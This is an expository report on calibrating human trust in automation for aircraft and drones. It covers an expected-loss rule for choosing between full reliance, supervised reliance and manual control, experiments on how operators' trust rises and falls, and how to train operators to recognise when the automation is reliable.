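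The comparison requires a measurement of the human's reliability, because people can be poor judges of when a machine would do better. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which students looked at about 200 pictures of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated detector answered after they did. The students then chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count in ten random trials, with 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

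That figure probably overstates how many thought they were better than the detector. In one of the experiments, some students said they relied on themselves because a reward ought to depend on their own performance, a reason unrelated to accuracy. But about a quarter of participants in one experiment said they trusted the detector less than themselves. Testers should therefore measure *h* under the same conditions and standard of success as *q*, instead of asking pilots how well they would do.

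High stakes can also push people towards human judgement for the wrong reason. Pearson (2016) reports an experiment in which 126 participants chose the safest route for a military convoy after a person and an automated tool gave conflicting advice. As the perceived risk rose, participants trusted the person more. In the expected-loss rule, however, *L* multiplies the human's failures as well as the automation's, so higher stakes favour whichever of them fails less often. If a failure in the fog example loses 10 points, the automation's expected loss is 1.5 and the pilot's is 4. If it loses 100, they are 15 and 40, and the automation's advantage is ten times as large. Higher stakes do make effort and attention less important, because these stay the same while the possible loss grows.

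### The same reliability in cruise and on landing

Suppose an autopilot fails 2% of the time both in cruise and on landing (another illustration). A failure in cruise costs 10 points, and the pilot has enough height and time to catch 90% of failures. A failure on landing costs 100, and the pilot catches only 30%. Before the cost of watching, the expected loss under supervision is

cruise: 0.02 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.02

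landing: 0.02 × 0.7 × 100 = 1.4.

At the same reliability, the expected loss from automation failures is 70 times higher during landing, because an uncaught failure causes 10 times the loss and there are 7 times as many failures that the pilot can't catch.

The table below adds the other losses to show which option is best. It assumes that watching loses 0.05 points, that flying by hand loses 0.3 points in effort, and that the pilot fails 1% of the time when flying by hand. A third column covers taxiing on an empty airfield, where a failure loses 1 point.

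| | Taxi | Cruise | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from a failure | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance of catching a failure | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Full reliance | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Supervised reliance | 0.052 | 0.07 | 1.45 |
| Manual control | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Best option | Full reliance | Supervised reliance | Manual control |

Each of the three options is best in one phase, although neither the automation's reliability nor the pilot's has changed. The result for landing is fragile, though, because supervised reliance would be better if the pilot could catch more than 37.5% of failures, or failed more than 1.15% of the time when landing by hand. Anyone using the rule should try a range of values before trusting the answer, especially for *d*, which is usually the hardest to find.

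*AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on approving autopilots for large aircraft, specifies how long test pilots wait after recognising a failure before starting to recover. The delay is three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, one second on approach, and zero in the last part of the landing, for example below 80 feet. The delays are shorter near the ground on the assumption that pilots pay closer attention there, but pilots also have less time to respond. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 12 feet a second, so from 80 feet it reaches the runway in about seven seconds.

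Pilots can take much longer to notice a failure than to react to it. The FAA warns that they may not notice a slow sideways drift in cruise for a significant period unless an alert detects the bank angle. A pilot might catch nearly every sudden failure in cruise but miss most gradual ones, so a single value of 90% for *d* would be wrong for both.

These delays also assume that a pilot is monitoring the autopilot. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1* (1965) based the three-second and one-second figures on procedures that required at least one pilot to do so at all times. The figures therefore don't apply to an operator who is supervising four drones. Even for airliners, the industry is re-examining such assumptions. GAMA (2023), an association of aircraft manufacturers, included pilot response time and assumptions about flight crews among the main topics of its review of human-factors recommendations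 after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### What pilots did in an optionally piloted aircraft

An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a person on board, which makes it convenient for testing automation under supervision. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 200 hours of tests from 2021 to 2023. The Canadian company Ribbit fitted a small two-seat aeroplane with a system that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. A safety pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground could take over. The tests covered summer and winter, with crosswinds up to the maximum demonstrated for the aircraft.

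Two test pilots and three test engineers later reviewed cockpit videos, flight displays and graphs from the flights. They estimated their trust in the system and their trust threshold at each moment, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In this model, the pilot takes over when the threshold rises above the pilot's trust.

During taxi the threshold was very low, because the aircraft was slow and the routes were fixed. The test pilot still sometimes preferred to taxi by hand when the day's test was about something else, because the system accelerated and braked more gently than a human pilot and the test pilot became impatient. The engineers thought the same behaviour was correct. The expected-loss rule can handle this if the delay counts as a loss from using the automation. During taxi, that loss can be enough to favour taxiing by hand because so little else is at stake.

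During take-off, the threshold rose as the aircraft gathered speed and the crew had more to monitor, including the engine, the remaining runway and possible debris. Wind raised it further. The pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot. A sudden nose-down movement just after lift-off caused distrust even when the movement was objectively safe. The threshold fell once the aircraft was high enough to recover from a stall or an engine failure, and *d* should also improve at that point.

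Keeping a hand over the switch is an easy way to increase *d*, the chance of catching a failure. In the landing example, raising *d* from 30% to 50% would cut the expected loss under supervision from 1.45 to 1.05, which is lower than the expected loss from flying by hand. Operators can often improve their supervision more by preparing to intervene than by watching the display more closely.

In cruise the pilot's hand moved away from the switch. The system always flew a smoother, more precise path than the test pilot, and trust slowly rose. But in some tests the aircraft had to rock back and forth at increasing rates so that engineers could measure its response. In these tests, the pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves than when the system flew it, although they knew the system had finer control. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the feeling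 of being in control and the physical stress of the motion. That may be right, but a pilot causing the motion can also stop it at once, so the preference wasn't necessarily irrational.

During landing, the threshold rose faster than during take-off and reached its highest level of the flight. After the aircraft left the runway, both trust and the threshold returned towards their taxi levels.

This pattern fits the expected-loss rule well, but it's weak evidence. There were only five participants, and they reconstructed their trust afterwards from recordings of tests that weren't designed to study it. They based their estimates partly on signs such as precautionary body language, so the hand over the switch doesn't independently confirm those estimates. Five of the paper's seven authors work for Ribbit, and the published curves are samples from selected flights. Wang and colleagues consider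 the approach insufficient for detailed numerical predictions. The study also describes what the pilots did, which may differ from what would have minimised losses.

### How much an alert is worth

The probability that a detector's alert is right depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is. Suppose a search drone's detector finds 95% of real targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else. The table covers 10,000 objects in two areas, one where 20% of the objects are targets and one where 1% are.

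| | 20% are targets | 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 2,000 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 1,900 | 95 |
| False alerts | 400 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 83% | 16% |
| Share of silences that are right | 98.7% | 99.9% |

The detector is identical in both areas, but in the second, false alerts outnumber correct ones five to one because there are many more objects that could cause them. An operator who moves there should rely less on the detector's alerts and slightly more on its silence. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same point about cars, where collisions are so rare that most warnings will be false even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate.

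An alert that is right 16% of the time can still be worth acting on. Suppose the operator loses 50 points for missing a target, 20 for breaking off the search needlessly, and 1 for looking at the camera picture, which settles whether the alert is right. Looking is then the best response in both areas. If there is no time to look, the best response depends on the base rate. In the first area, the expected loss is about 41 points for ignoring an alert and about 3.5 for breaking off, so the operator should break off. In the second, it is about 8 for ignoring an alert and about 17 for breaking off, so the operator should carry on.

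Few people can work out in their heads, from a hit rate, how likely an alert is to be right. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) tested which figures help most. Sixty students had to steer a simulated swarm of drones and report any person who appeared in its photographs. A detector helped them, but checking its answer meant switching away from the steering display. One group learned the detector's hit rate and how often it correctly stayed silent when there was no threat. Another learned how often its alerts and its silences were right, and a third learned only its overall success rate.

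The type of figure students were given made a large difference to how they treated a detector's silence. The less reliable of the two detectors was right 92% of the time when it stayed silent. Students who knew this left 84% of silences unchecked, compared with 38% in the group given the hit rate. They also averaged 11.0 points out of 15 on the two tasks combined, compared with 10.6 for the group given the overall success rate and 9.9 for the hit-rate group. The type of figure had no clear effect on students' stated trust or on how often they followed an alert without checking it.

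Du and colleagues' ideal of leaving 92% of silences unchecked is doubtful, because the students couldn't tell which silences were wrong. Each silence therefore carried the same expected loss, so either all of them were worth checking or none were. The combined scores are better evidence that people should be given the probability they need for the decision, with the base rate already included. Someone then has to recalculate that probability whenever the drone moves to an area where targets are rarer or more common.

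### Rules for use in flight

No operator can estimate six quantities and compare three formulas while flying. Planners and engineers can instead do the arithmetic before the flight and give the operator the result as a rule.

Airliner pilots already use rules of this kind. On approach, for example, they only have to remember a minimum height in feet for using the autopilot. Under the FAA's guidance, testers introduce a failure at a safe but representative height, allow time for the pilot to notice and react, and then recover without manoeuvring too sharply. The height lost helps determine how low the autopilot may stay engaged.

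A usable rule needs an entry condition for starting to rely on the automation and an exit condition for stopping, and the operator must be able to observe both. "Take over if navigation becomes unreliable" is a poor exit condition because a drone may already be in the wrong place by then. The card below uses invented numbers for a hypothetical camera drone whose display shows how many ground features it is tracking.

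| Condition | What the operator does | When to change |
|---|---|---|
| Textured ground, above 20 metres, nobody below | Leaves the drone to navigate and checks its position every minute | Fewer than 60 features, or people below |
| Textured ground, under 20 metres or near people | Watches continuously with both thumbs on the sticks | Fewer than 60 features, or a sudden jump in position |
| Featureless ground, drone in plain sight | Flies by hand | More than 100 features for 30 seconds |
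| No evidence | Stays out, or returns by hand to the last tested condition | Back in a tested condition |

The card has few rows because an operator has to remember it. Planners can merge conditions from the full reliability table if the best option is the same in all of them. They should keep two conditions separate if the best option differs, even if the automation is equally reliable in both, as it was in cruise and on landing.

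### The risk of taking over

Another objection is that taking over can cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than eliminate them, because designers often leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. An operator who takes over suddenly has to work out what the automation was doing and what has gone wrong while flying the aircraft. The value of *h* that testers measured with pilots already at the controls is therefore too optimistic for the first moments after a takeover.

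The aircraft may also lurch when the automation disengages. US federal regulations (eCFR) limit this disturbance on large aircraft, even in rare conditions. The pilot still needs to be ready, because the limits on dangerous deviations after a malfunction assume that the pilot starts correcting within a reasonable time.

Watching the automation also leads to some needless takeovers, which the simple formula leaves out. If the operator interrupts 5% of the landings that were going well, and each interruption loses 2 points, the expected loss rises by 0.98 × 0.05 × 2, or about 0.1. That is twice the loss from watching itself in the earlier landing example.

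The expected-loss rule can include the risk of a handover. Suppose that over sand the expected loss is 0.10 a minute with the automation flying and 0.04 with the operator flying, and each handover adds 0.15. Taking over and handing back adds 0.30 in total, while manual control reduces the loss by 0.06 a minute, so taking over is worthwhile only if the sand takes more than five minutes to cross. On a shorter crossing, the operator should watch the automation closely or fly around the sand. A planned handover, with the drone hovering high over gravel before it reaches the sand, should add much less expected loss than an emergency one, so it can be worthwhile for a shorter crossing.

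The burden of handovers is also the reason for leaving a gap between the entry and exit conditions. If the operator took over below 80 features and handed back above 80, patchy ground could force a switch every few seconds. Limits of 60 and 100 prevent small fluctuations from causing repeated switches. The FAA's guidance on speed protection uses a similar margin. If an aircraft in level flight slightly exceeds its maximum operating speed, the autopilot could slow it by climbing, but leaving the assigned altitude could bring it into conflict with other traffic. The FAA therefore prefers the autopilot to hold altitude until the excess passes a margin, for example six knots.

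A wider margin means fewer switches but more time in the worse option. Where failures have serious consequences, most of the delay should come before the operator starts relying on the automation again. The exit limit must still leave the operator enough time to take over, so engineers should set it above the point at which navigation fails.

### What to do in unknown conditions

Some conditions will have few test flights or none. If there are a few, planners can use the upper limit of the failure rate in the rule instead of the observed rate. Ten flights over snow without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. If a failure loses 10 points and the operator can catch 90% of failures, as in the cruise example, supervised reliance still has a lower expected loss than manual control (0.31 against 0.40). With the landing figures, its expected loss is about 18, against 1.3 for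 manual control. An operator could reasonably let the drone fly itself over snow at a safe height while watching it closely, but should land it by hand. Supervised flights like these also add evidence to the table.

If the automation has never flown in a condition, the cautious assumption is that it will fail there. Manual control then becomes the default, but only if there is evidence that the operator can fly by hand in that condition. If there is no evidence that either the automation or the operator can fly the drone, as may be the case over a snowfield in fog, it should stay on the ground.

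## How operators' trust moves when reliability changes

A card of rules only helps if the operator follows it, and operators who trust the automation more or less than the card assumes are likely to deviate from it. Much of their trust comes from experience, but learning this way is slow, and a bad condition has often ended before the operator has learned how bad it was.

### A simple model of learning from experience

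Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the delta rule. After each use, trust moves part of the way towards the latest result:

*T*′ = *T* + *a*(*x* − *T*)

*T* is the operator's trust before using the automation, defined here as the success rate the operator expects, and *T*′ is the trust afterwards. The outcome, *x*, is 1 if the automation succeeded and 0 if it failed. The learning rate, *a*, determines how much trust changes after each use.

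Suppose the camera drone from the earlier examples moves from gravel, where it is right 98% of the time, to snow, where it is right 58% of the time. The operator's trust starts at 0.98 and *a* is 0.1. On average, each flight closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after *n* flights the expected trust is

0.58 + 0.40 × 0.9ⁿ.

Trust takes about 20 flights to come within 0.05 of the new level. If the snow lasts for only ten flights, expected trust falls to 0.72, which is still 14 points too high. When the drone returns to gravel, 0.72 is 26 points too low, and trust needs another 16 flights to come within 0.05 of the right level. An operator who leaves the drone alone only when trust is at least 85% would typically do so on the first four flights over snow, but not on the first seven back over gravel.

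Even that recovery depends on the operator continuing to see how the automation performs. An operator who loses trust and flies by hand sees no new results from the automation, so *T* does not change.

A higher learning rate shortens the delay but makes trust less stable, as these illustrative figures show.

| Learning rate | Flights needed to come within 0.05 | Expected trust after ten flights over snow | Trust after one failure over gravel |
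|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 69 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

For the operator with a rate of 0.4, one failed flight over gravel lowers trust to roughly the level warranted over snow. The drone fails on 2% of gravel flights, so this operator will regularly mistake a chance failure for a change in conditions. The operator with a rate of 0.03 won't make that mistake, but will barely notice a real change.

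### How well the model fits people

The learning rate of 0.1 is only an illustration. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, estimated actual learning rates from three earlier experiments in which 240 students classified ships with the help of an automated aid. After each ship, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one group, for example, it was 90% for 40 ships, 30% for the next 40, and 90% again for the last 80.

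On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability but lagged behind it and never fully reached it. The latest result also strongly affected their estimates. A single learning rate couldn't reproduce both patterns well, because a rate high enough to match the jump after each result made the slower drift too fast.

In the model that fitted best overall, a person keeps two running estimates, one slow and one fast. The slow estimate's learning rate averaged between 0.01 and 0.04 in the various groups, and the fast estimate's between 0.11 and 0.44. The person uses the fast estimate when the two differ by more than a threshold, typically about 0.3, and the slow one otherwise.

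The illustrative rate of 0.1 lies between the two ranges. By the same arithmetic, the slow estimate alone would take about 50 to 200 flights to come within 0.05 of the drone's reliability over snow, and the fast one would take 4 to 18.

Having both rates doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose an operator with rates of 0.03 and 0.4 and a switching point of 0.3 starts with trust of 0.98. After one failure, the fast estimate falls to 0.59 and the slow one to 0.95. They differ by more than 0.3, so the operator's trust drops to 0.59. If the next flight succeeds, the fast estimate rises to 0.75, the gap narrows to 0.2, and trust returns to 0.95. The operator's trust drops sharply after each failure and recovers after the next success, even though the slow estimate hardly changes.

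The students also differed a great deal. For 83% of them, one of the models clearly fitted best. Among these students, a model with no learning was the best fit for 7% to 47%, depending on the group. The 47% was in the group whose aid fell from 90% to 70% reliability and then recovered. A drop of that size would matter a great deal to a pilot, but nearly half of these students gave estimates that didn't clearly follow it.

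Very few students behaved as if every past result counted equally. An operator who weighted results that way after 500 flights over gravel would need about 3,500 flights over snow to come within 0.05 of the right figure. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes an attempt to identify in advance the people whose trust doesn't follow a standard statistical pattern of learning. The predictions were right 70% of the time, which is probably not accurate enough to decide who should supervise an aircraft.

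### Why failures change trust more than successes

Researchers have often found that people lose trust faster than they gain it. In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials, and a pump failed in two of those trials. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each failure.

It is hard to generalise from two failures. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) used an aid that failed much more often. In the study, 75 people saw a series of pictures and then took a memory test with 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had seen. For each pair, participants chose a picture, saw the aid's recommendation, gave a final answer, and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending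 on the group.

| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures changed trust about three times as much as successes. The delta rule produces the same pattern with no built-in overreaction to failures. If trust is already 75 out of 100, a success can raise it by at most 25 points, while a failure could lower it by 75. With a learning rate of 0.05, the rule gives +1.25 for a success and −3.75 for a failure, very close to the results for people who were right throughout. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from trust being high to begin with.

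The other differences in the table are harder to justify. When the aid was wrong and the participant had been right at first, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant's final answer was wrong, but by only 3.7 if it was right. Participants judged the same mistake less harshly when it did no harm, which Yang and colleagues call outcome bias. A pilot with this bias would learn too little from an aid's navigation error over an empty field, although the same error could be disastrous on landing.

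Participants' trust also showed a contrast effect. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant had first been wrong (1.9 points) than when the participant had already been right (1.2). A wrong recommendation seemed to lower trust more when the participant had known the answer, but the evidence for this was weaker. An operator may therefore gain too little trust in automation that reliably does easy work, even though those successes are also evidence of its reliability.

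*Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) reports an experiment in which 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. People who expected automation to be trustworthy responded more than others to changes in the aid's reliability, whether it improved or got worse.

This difference disappeared when the experimenters changed what participants believed caused the aid's errors. The proposed explanation is that people who blame something outside the automation learn which situations are difficult for it. An operator who blames a navigation error on snow has reason to trust the drone less over snow but just as much as before over gravel, while one who concludes that the drone is no good has reason to trust it less everywhere.

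### When the automation improves

Operators don't always trust automation more when it becomes more reliable, for example after a repair or when the weather clears. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in a display with an automated aid, and changed the aid's reliability over 300 trials. When reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and declined. Trust also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, Dalhousie University's account of the work for general readers, adds that these users never regained any trust. In a second experiment, where reliability rose from 70% to 100%, trust rose too.

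The delta rule can't explain the results of the group that started at 50%. If the aid improved steadily, the trust of a learner with a rate of 0.1 would soon be only about 2 points behind the aid's reliability. The step sizes measured by Yang and colleagues explain slightly more. If every success added 1.2 points and every failure took away 3.7, trust would fall whenever the aid was right less than about 76% of the time. That could account for the early decline and for the better result when the aid started at 70%, but not for trust continuing to fall as the aid approached perfection.

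People who had decided the aid was useless may have stopped paying attention to whether it was right. Rittenberg and colleagues also found that the aid's reliability influenced trust more when users became more confident in themselves. They suggest that people should start using automation only once it is reliable enough. This gives a team introducing a new aircraft a reason to keep early, unreliable versions with the test crew.

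A study of driving seems to contradict all this. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, showed 42 students videos of an automated car. Each session began with ten videos in which the car always succeeded or always failed. In the next 20 it failed once, four times or six times, for success rates of 95%, 80% and 70%. After ten failures, students rated their trust below 2 on a seven-point scale, but their ratings rose to between 3.3 and 3.9 on the next video and settled by about the fourth. After ten successes, ratings settled by about the second. Ratings also differed clearly among the three success rates.

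This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the students learned how often the car failed. They rated the car after seeing how each video ended, and their ratings dropped sharply after a failure and recovered after the next success. Because the videos were in random order, about three in ten students had just watched a failure at any point in the 70% session. Their low ratings would pull down the group's average from the first video onward, even if nobody had learned anything about the failure rate.

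The students also had to decide partway through each video, before seeing the outcome, whether they would take over, which is closer to the decision an operator makes. Their choices depended on whether the session had opened with ten successes or ten failures, and the car's success rate had no clear effect. This fits the slower learning in the other experiments, though the students were watching videos and risked nothing by choosing badly.

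### Why steady performance makes failures harder to notice

Operators also have to notice failures to learn from them. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether failures are harder to notice when the automation's reliability is consistent. Twenty-four people flew a simulated aircraft, steering and managing the fuel by hand while automation monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The automation corrected most of them, and the participant had to catch the rest.

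For half the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 for the others. For the rest, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. In the first block, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how many of the malfunctions the automation missed they caught themselves, but in every later block the group with variable automation caught more. After the fourth block, that group caught over 80%, while the detection rate of the group with constant automation stayed low.

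Surprisingly, within the constant group it made no significant difference whether the automation caught 14 of 16 malfunctions or 9. Even when it regularly missed 7, participants became inattentive because its performance didn't change.

The researchers borrowed an explanation from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that a person forms on first meeting something and strengthens each time it behaves the same way. Nothing makes operators reconsider their view of automation whose reliability is constant, so their attention goes elsewhere. They keep checking automation whose reliability varies because their view of it keeps proving wrong.

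Participants with variable automation caught more malfunctions than the others without doing worse at steering or fuel management, so the others gained nothing measurable from their inattention. That inattention might otherwise seem sensible, since the experimenters had told all participants to concentrate on those two tasks, and a missed malfunction corrected itself after ten seconds.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report two experiments with 40 people in all. People monitored gauges less well when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, and the difference became substantial after about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes, the automation stopped working altogether. Participants who were used to constant reliability then improved but never caught up with the rest. When monitoring the gauges was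 the only task, people did it very well whether or not reliability varied, so the problem seems to require both competing tasks and constant reliability.

In the expected-loss rule, this inattention lowers *d*, the operator's chance of catching a failure. A value of *d* that testers measured in the first ten minutes may be much too high an hour later. It also distorts learning. If the operator doesn't notice a failure and counts it as a success, trust settles at

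1 − *d*(1 − *r*),

where *r* is the automation's true reliability. (This assumes the operator never finds out about the missed failures later.) For the drone over snow, *r* is 0.58. An operator who notices only half of its failures will eventually expect it to be right 79% of the time, and further flights won't correct the error.

Making good automation less reliable to keep operators alert would usually do more harm than good. But managers shouldn't take a long, uneventful record as a sign that supervision is working, because supervision is most likely to weaken when nothing has gone wrong for a long time.

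### One drone's failures and trust in the others

An operator who supervises several drones also has to decide how much to trust the others when one fails. In earlier laboratory work, one unreliable unit lowered people's trust in all the units, which researchers call the pull-down effect.

*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues with 13 experienced fighter pilots. The pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator, each with four drones. They had to watch the drones for errors and choose one to strike a ground target. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable.

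The pilots' trust in the reliable drones didn't fall significantly, but the unreliable drone increased their workload. The researchers had also given some drones different names and suggested that their capabilities differed, hoping to help pilots distinguish between them, but this had no clear effect.

The result may mean that experienced pilots judge each machine on its own record, or that the simulator was more realistic than earlier tasks. With only 13 pilots, the study may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. Lyons told Dolan that the study needs to be repeated with other people and in other settings.

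When one drone fails, whether an operator should trust the others less depends on the cause. A dirty lens on one drone is no reason to distrust the rest, but an error in a shared map or a faulty update to the whole fleet is a reason to trust every affected drone less immediately. An operator who always judged each drone only on its own record would have to see the same failure several times before trusting all the affected drones less.

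So the operator needs to know what the drones have in common. Watching the other drones more closely is sensible until someone finds the cause.

### How far the laboratory results apply to trained crews

Most of this evidence comes from students doing short, simple tasks. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues ran a more realistic study with 22 US Army drone operators, who averaged almost 900 flight hours. Each flew a 60-minute mission in the Army's simulator, searching for an important target while a new system raised alerts about armoured vehicles. The alerts were right 90% of the time for half the operators and 70% for the rest.

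Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. Based on earlier research, Wilson and colleagues had expected the averages to differ by a full standard deviation, a large effect, but the actual difference was less than a fifth of that. Operators with the better system still said it analysed problems more consistently, and they were more willing to believe it over themselves when unsure.

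The study was meant to include 34 operators, but the pandemic disrupted recruitment. With 11 in each group, it had only about a 60% chance of detecting the large effect it was designed to find. It is therefore weak evidence that reliability doesn't affect trained operators' trust, but it suggests that the effect may be smaller outside the laboratory.

Tiredness seemed to widen the gap in trust between the two systems. The sessions took place in the evening, after duty days of 12 hours or more. The gap was 5.0 points among the operators who felt most tired and 0.4 among those who felt least tired. Wilson and colleagues suggest that tired people treat checking the system as an extra task, and become less willing to do it for a system that often wastes their time. This is plausible, but dividing 22 people by two systems and three levels of tiredness leaves fewer than four in each group on average.

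Laboratory participants also get far more practice and much better feedback than pilots do. In the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues, most participants completed 40 trials in about nine minutes, and each trial ended with a message showing whether the answer was correct. A pilot who makes two flights a week needs 20 weeks to complete 40 flights, and the snow may have melted by then. After many of those flights, nobody will tell the pilot how close the navigation came to failing.

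The measured learning rates therefore shouldn't be used to predict how a particular crew will behave. Crews will probably still be slow to adjust their trust, because experienced pilots with only results to go on can't tell bad luck from a real change in reliability after one result any better than students can.

### Remembering experience by condition

Pilots usually have more information than the automation's past results. The delta rule keeps a single level of trust for all conditions, so an operator who follows it has to relearn every winter how much to trust the automation in snow. People can instead remember how the automation performed in similar conditions.

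Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, built a computer model of a person who learns in this way. The task is to find a target in pictures from a drone. Before each search, the person chooses between two sources of help. An automated assistant immediately displays an arrow, which points the right way 70% of the time. A human commander is always right but takes five seconds to answer.

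The display also shows clues about whether the arrow will be right. The arrow is wrong if the data are more than 24 hours old or come from only one sensor. Some versions of the task show both clues, and others show only one.

The model stores every search as a memory of the clues, the choice and the result. The strength of a memory is

ln(1/√*t*₁ + 1/√*t*₂ + …) + noise,

where each *t* is the time since the person formed or recalled it. Memories therefore become stronger with use and fade with time. When new clues appear, the model averages the results of past searches, giving more weight to strong memories and to those with similar clues, and chooses the option with the shorter expected search. Asked at the end how reliable the assistant was, the model gave averages of 77% to 81%, depending on the clues, and the 16 human participants gave 74% to 82%. Both were somewhat too generous.

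Lebiere and colleagues then used the model to predict what would happen if conditions changed. After a change, the model's memories of the old condition outnumber its more recent memories of the new one, so the old ones dominate at first and gradually give way. When the model moved from one clue to two, for instance, it still chose the assistant on almost 60% of the searches where the arrow was wrong, although the display now made these searches recognisable. With longer practice, it chose better than a model that had seen both clues from the start.

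The timing of failures also mattered. Adding failures at random lowered the assistant's reliability from 70% to about 63% and made the model choose the commander 8 to 12 percentage points more often. Concentrating the same number of failures in the first third of the task added another 7 to 9 points, because the model had few good experiences to offset them. Concentrating them in the middle third had about the same effect as scattering them.

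Nobody has yet tested these predictions on people, and one of them is unclear. Lebiere and colleagues write that early failures also lowered the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability, but their table shows slightly higher estimates with the failures than without them. Still, the prediction that early failures do lasting damage agrees with the experiment in which trust in an aid that began at 50% reliability never recovered.

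An operator who keeps the conditions separate can recognise a change sooner. Suppose the operator knows that the drone fails on 2% of flights over gravel and 42% over snow, and that one flight in five is over snow, but can't see the ground. Because failure is 21 times as likely over snow, a single failure raises the probability that the drone is over snow from 20% to 84%. The first failure over snow takes two or three flights on average, so this operator needs about three flights to recognise the change, compared with 20 under the delta rule. An operator who can see the snow and knows how it affects the camera doesn't need to wait for a failure.

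## Training operators to recognise when the automation is reliable

Drone operators who learn only from the automation's results need several flights, including some failures, to notice that conditions have changed. If they learn in training how conditions affect the automation's performance, they can take over when they see snow ahead instead of after the drone has drifted. Training should prepare them to adjust how much they rely on the automation as conditions change.

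### What operators have to learn

Operators need to know how to recognise each condition that matters, why the automation performs worse in it, and what to do. The facts come from the table of conditional reliability, but it has hundreds of cells, too many to memorise, so trainers should concentrate on the conditions in which the best choice changes. The table below gives four examples for a camera drone.

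| Condition | How to recognise it | Why the automation may do worse | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth sand or fresh snow | The ground looks uniform and the drone tracks fewer features | The camera has too little to track | Fly by hand or go around |
| Smudged lens | A blur stays in one part of the picture while the ground moves | It hides features, which matters most where there are few | Avoid thinly textured ground and clean the lens after landing |
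| Earlier interference with satellite navigation | The display may look normal, so check where the drone has been | The receiver may still have a false position | Compare the position with a landmark |
| New software | Check the version number in the aircraft's records | Earlier test results may no longer apply | Wait for new test flights |

Operators can see only the first two conditions in the camera picture. They have to learn to check the records for the others, because they may see nothing in flight that prompts them to.

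Training should include the reasons behind the instructions, even though an operator could follow the instructions without them, because the reasons help with conditions that aren't on the list. An operator who knows that the camera needs texture can guess that calm water will be a problem too.

### Telling operators the overall reliability

Operators who are told that the automation is right 80% of the time may use the figure badly. *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017) describes a 2002 laboratory study in which some participants agreed with an automated aid about as often as they believed it was right. If the aid was 80% reliable, they followed it about 80% of the time.

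This sounds reasonable but leads to more mistakes. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the operator has no idea which of the aid's answers are wrong. An operator who follows it on a random 80% of occasions will be right

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the time. The first term covers the occasions when the operator follows a correct answer, and the second those when the operator rejects a wrong one. Following the aid every time would give 80%. Disagreeing with it helps only if the operator has some way of telling which answers are likely to be wrong, and an overall figure doesn't provide one.

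Numbers can help operators. The students in Du and colleagues' drone-swarm experiment did best when given the figures they needed for the decision. For the hypothetical camera drone, those would be separate figures for gravel and sand.

### Telling operators when the automation is reliable

Woroch and colleagues tested this kind of training for the FAA, using words instead of figures. Their 16 volunteers from the agency's technical centre had no experience of managing air traffic flows. In each scenario, they had four minutes to find new routes for five aircraft after a storm closed the planned one. Each of the six alternatives had a score based on weather, congestion and delay. Participants had to select a route and wait three seconds to see its details.

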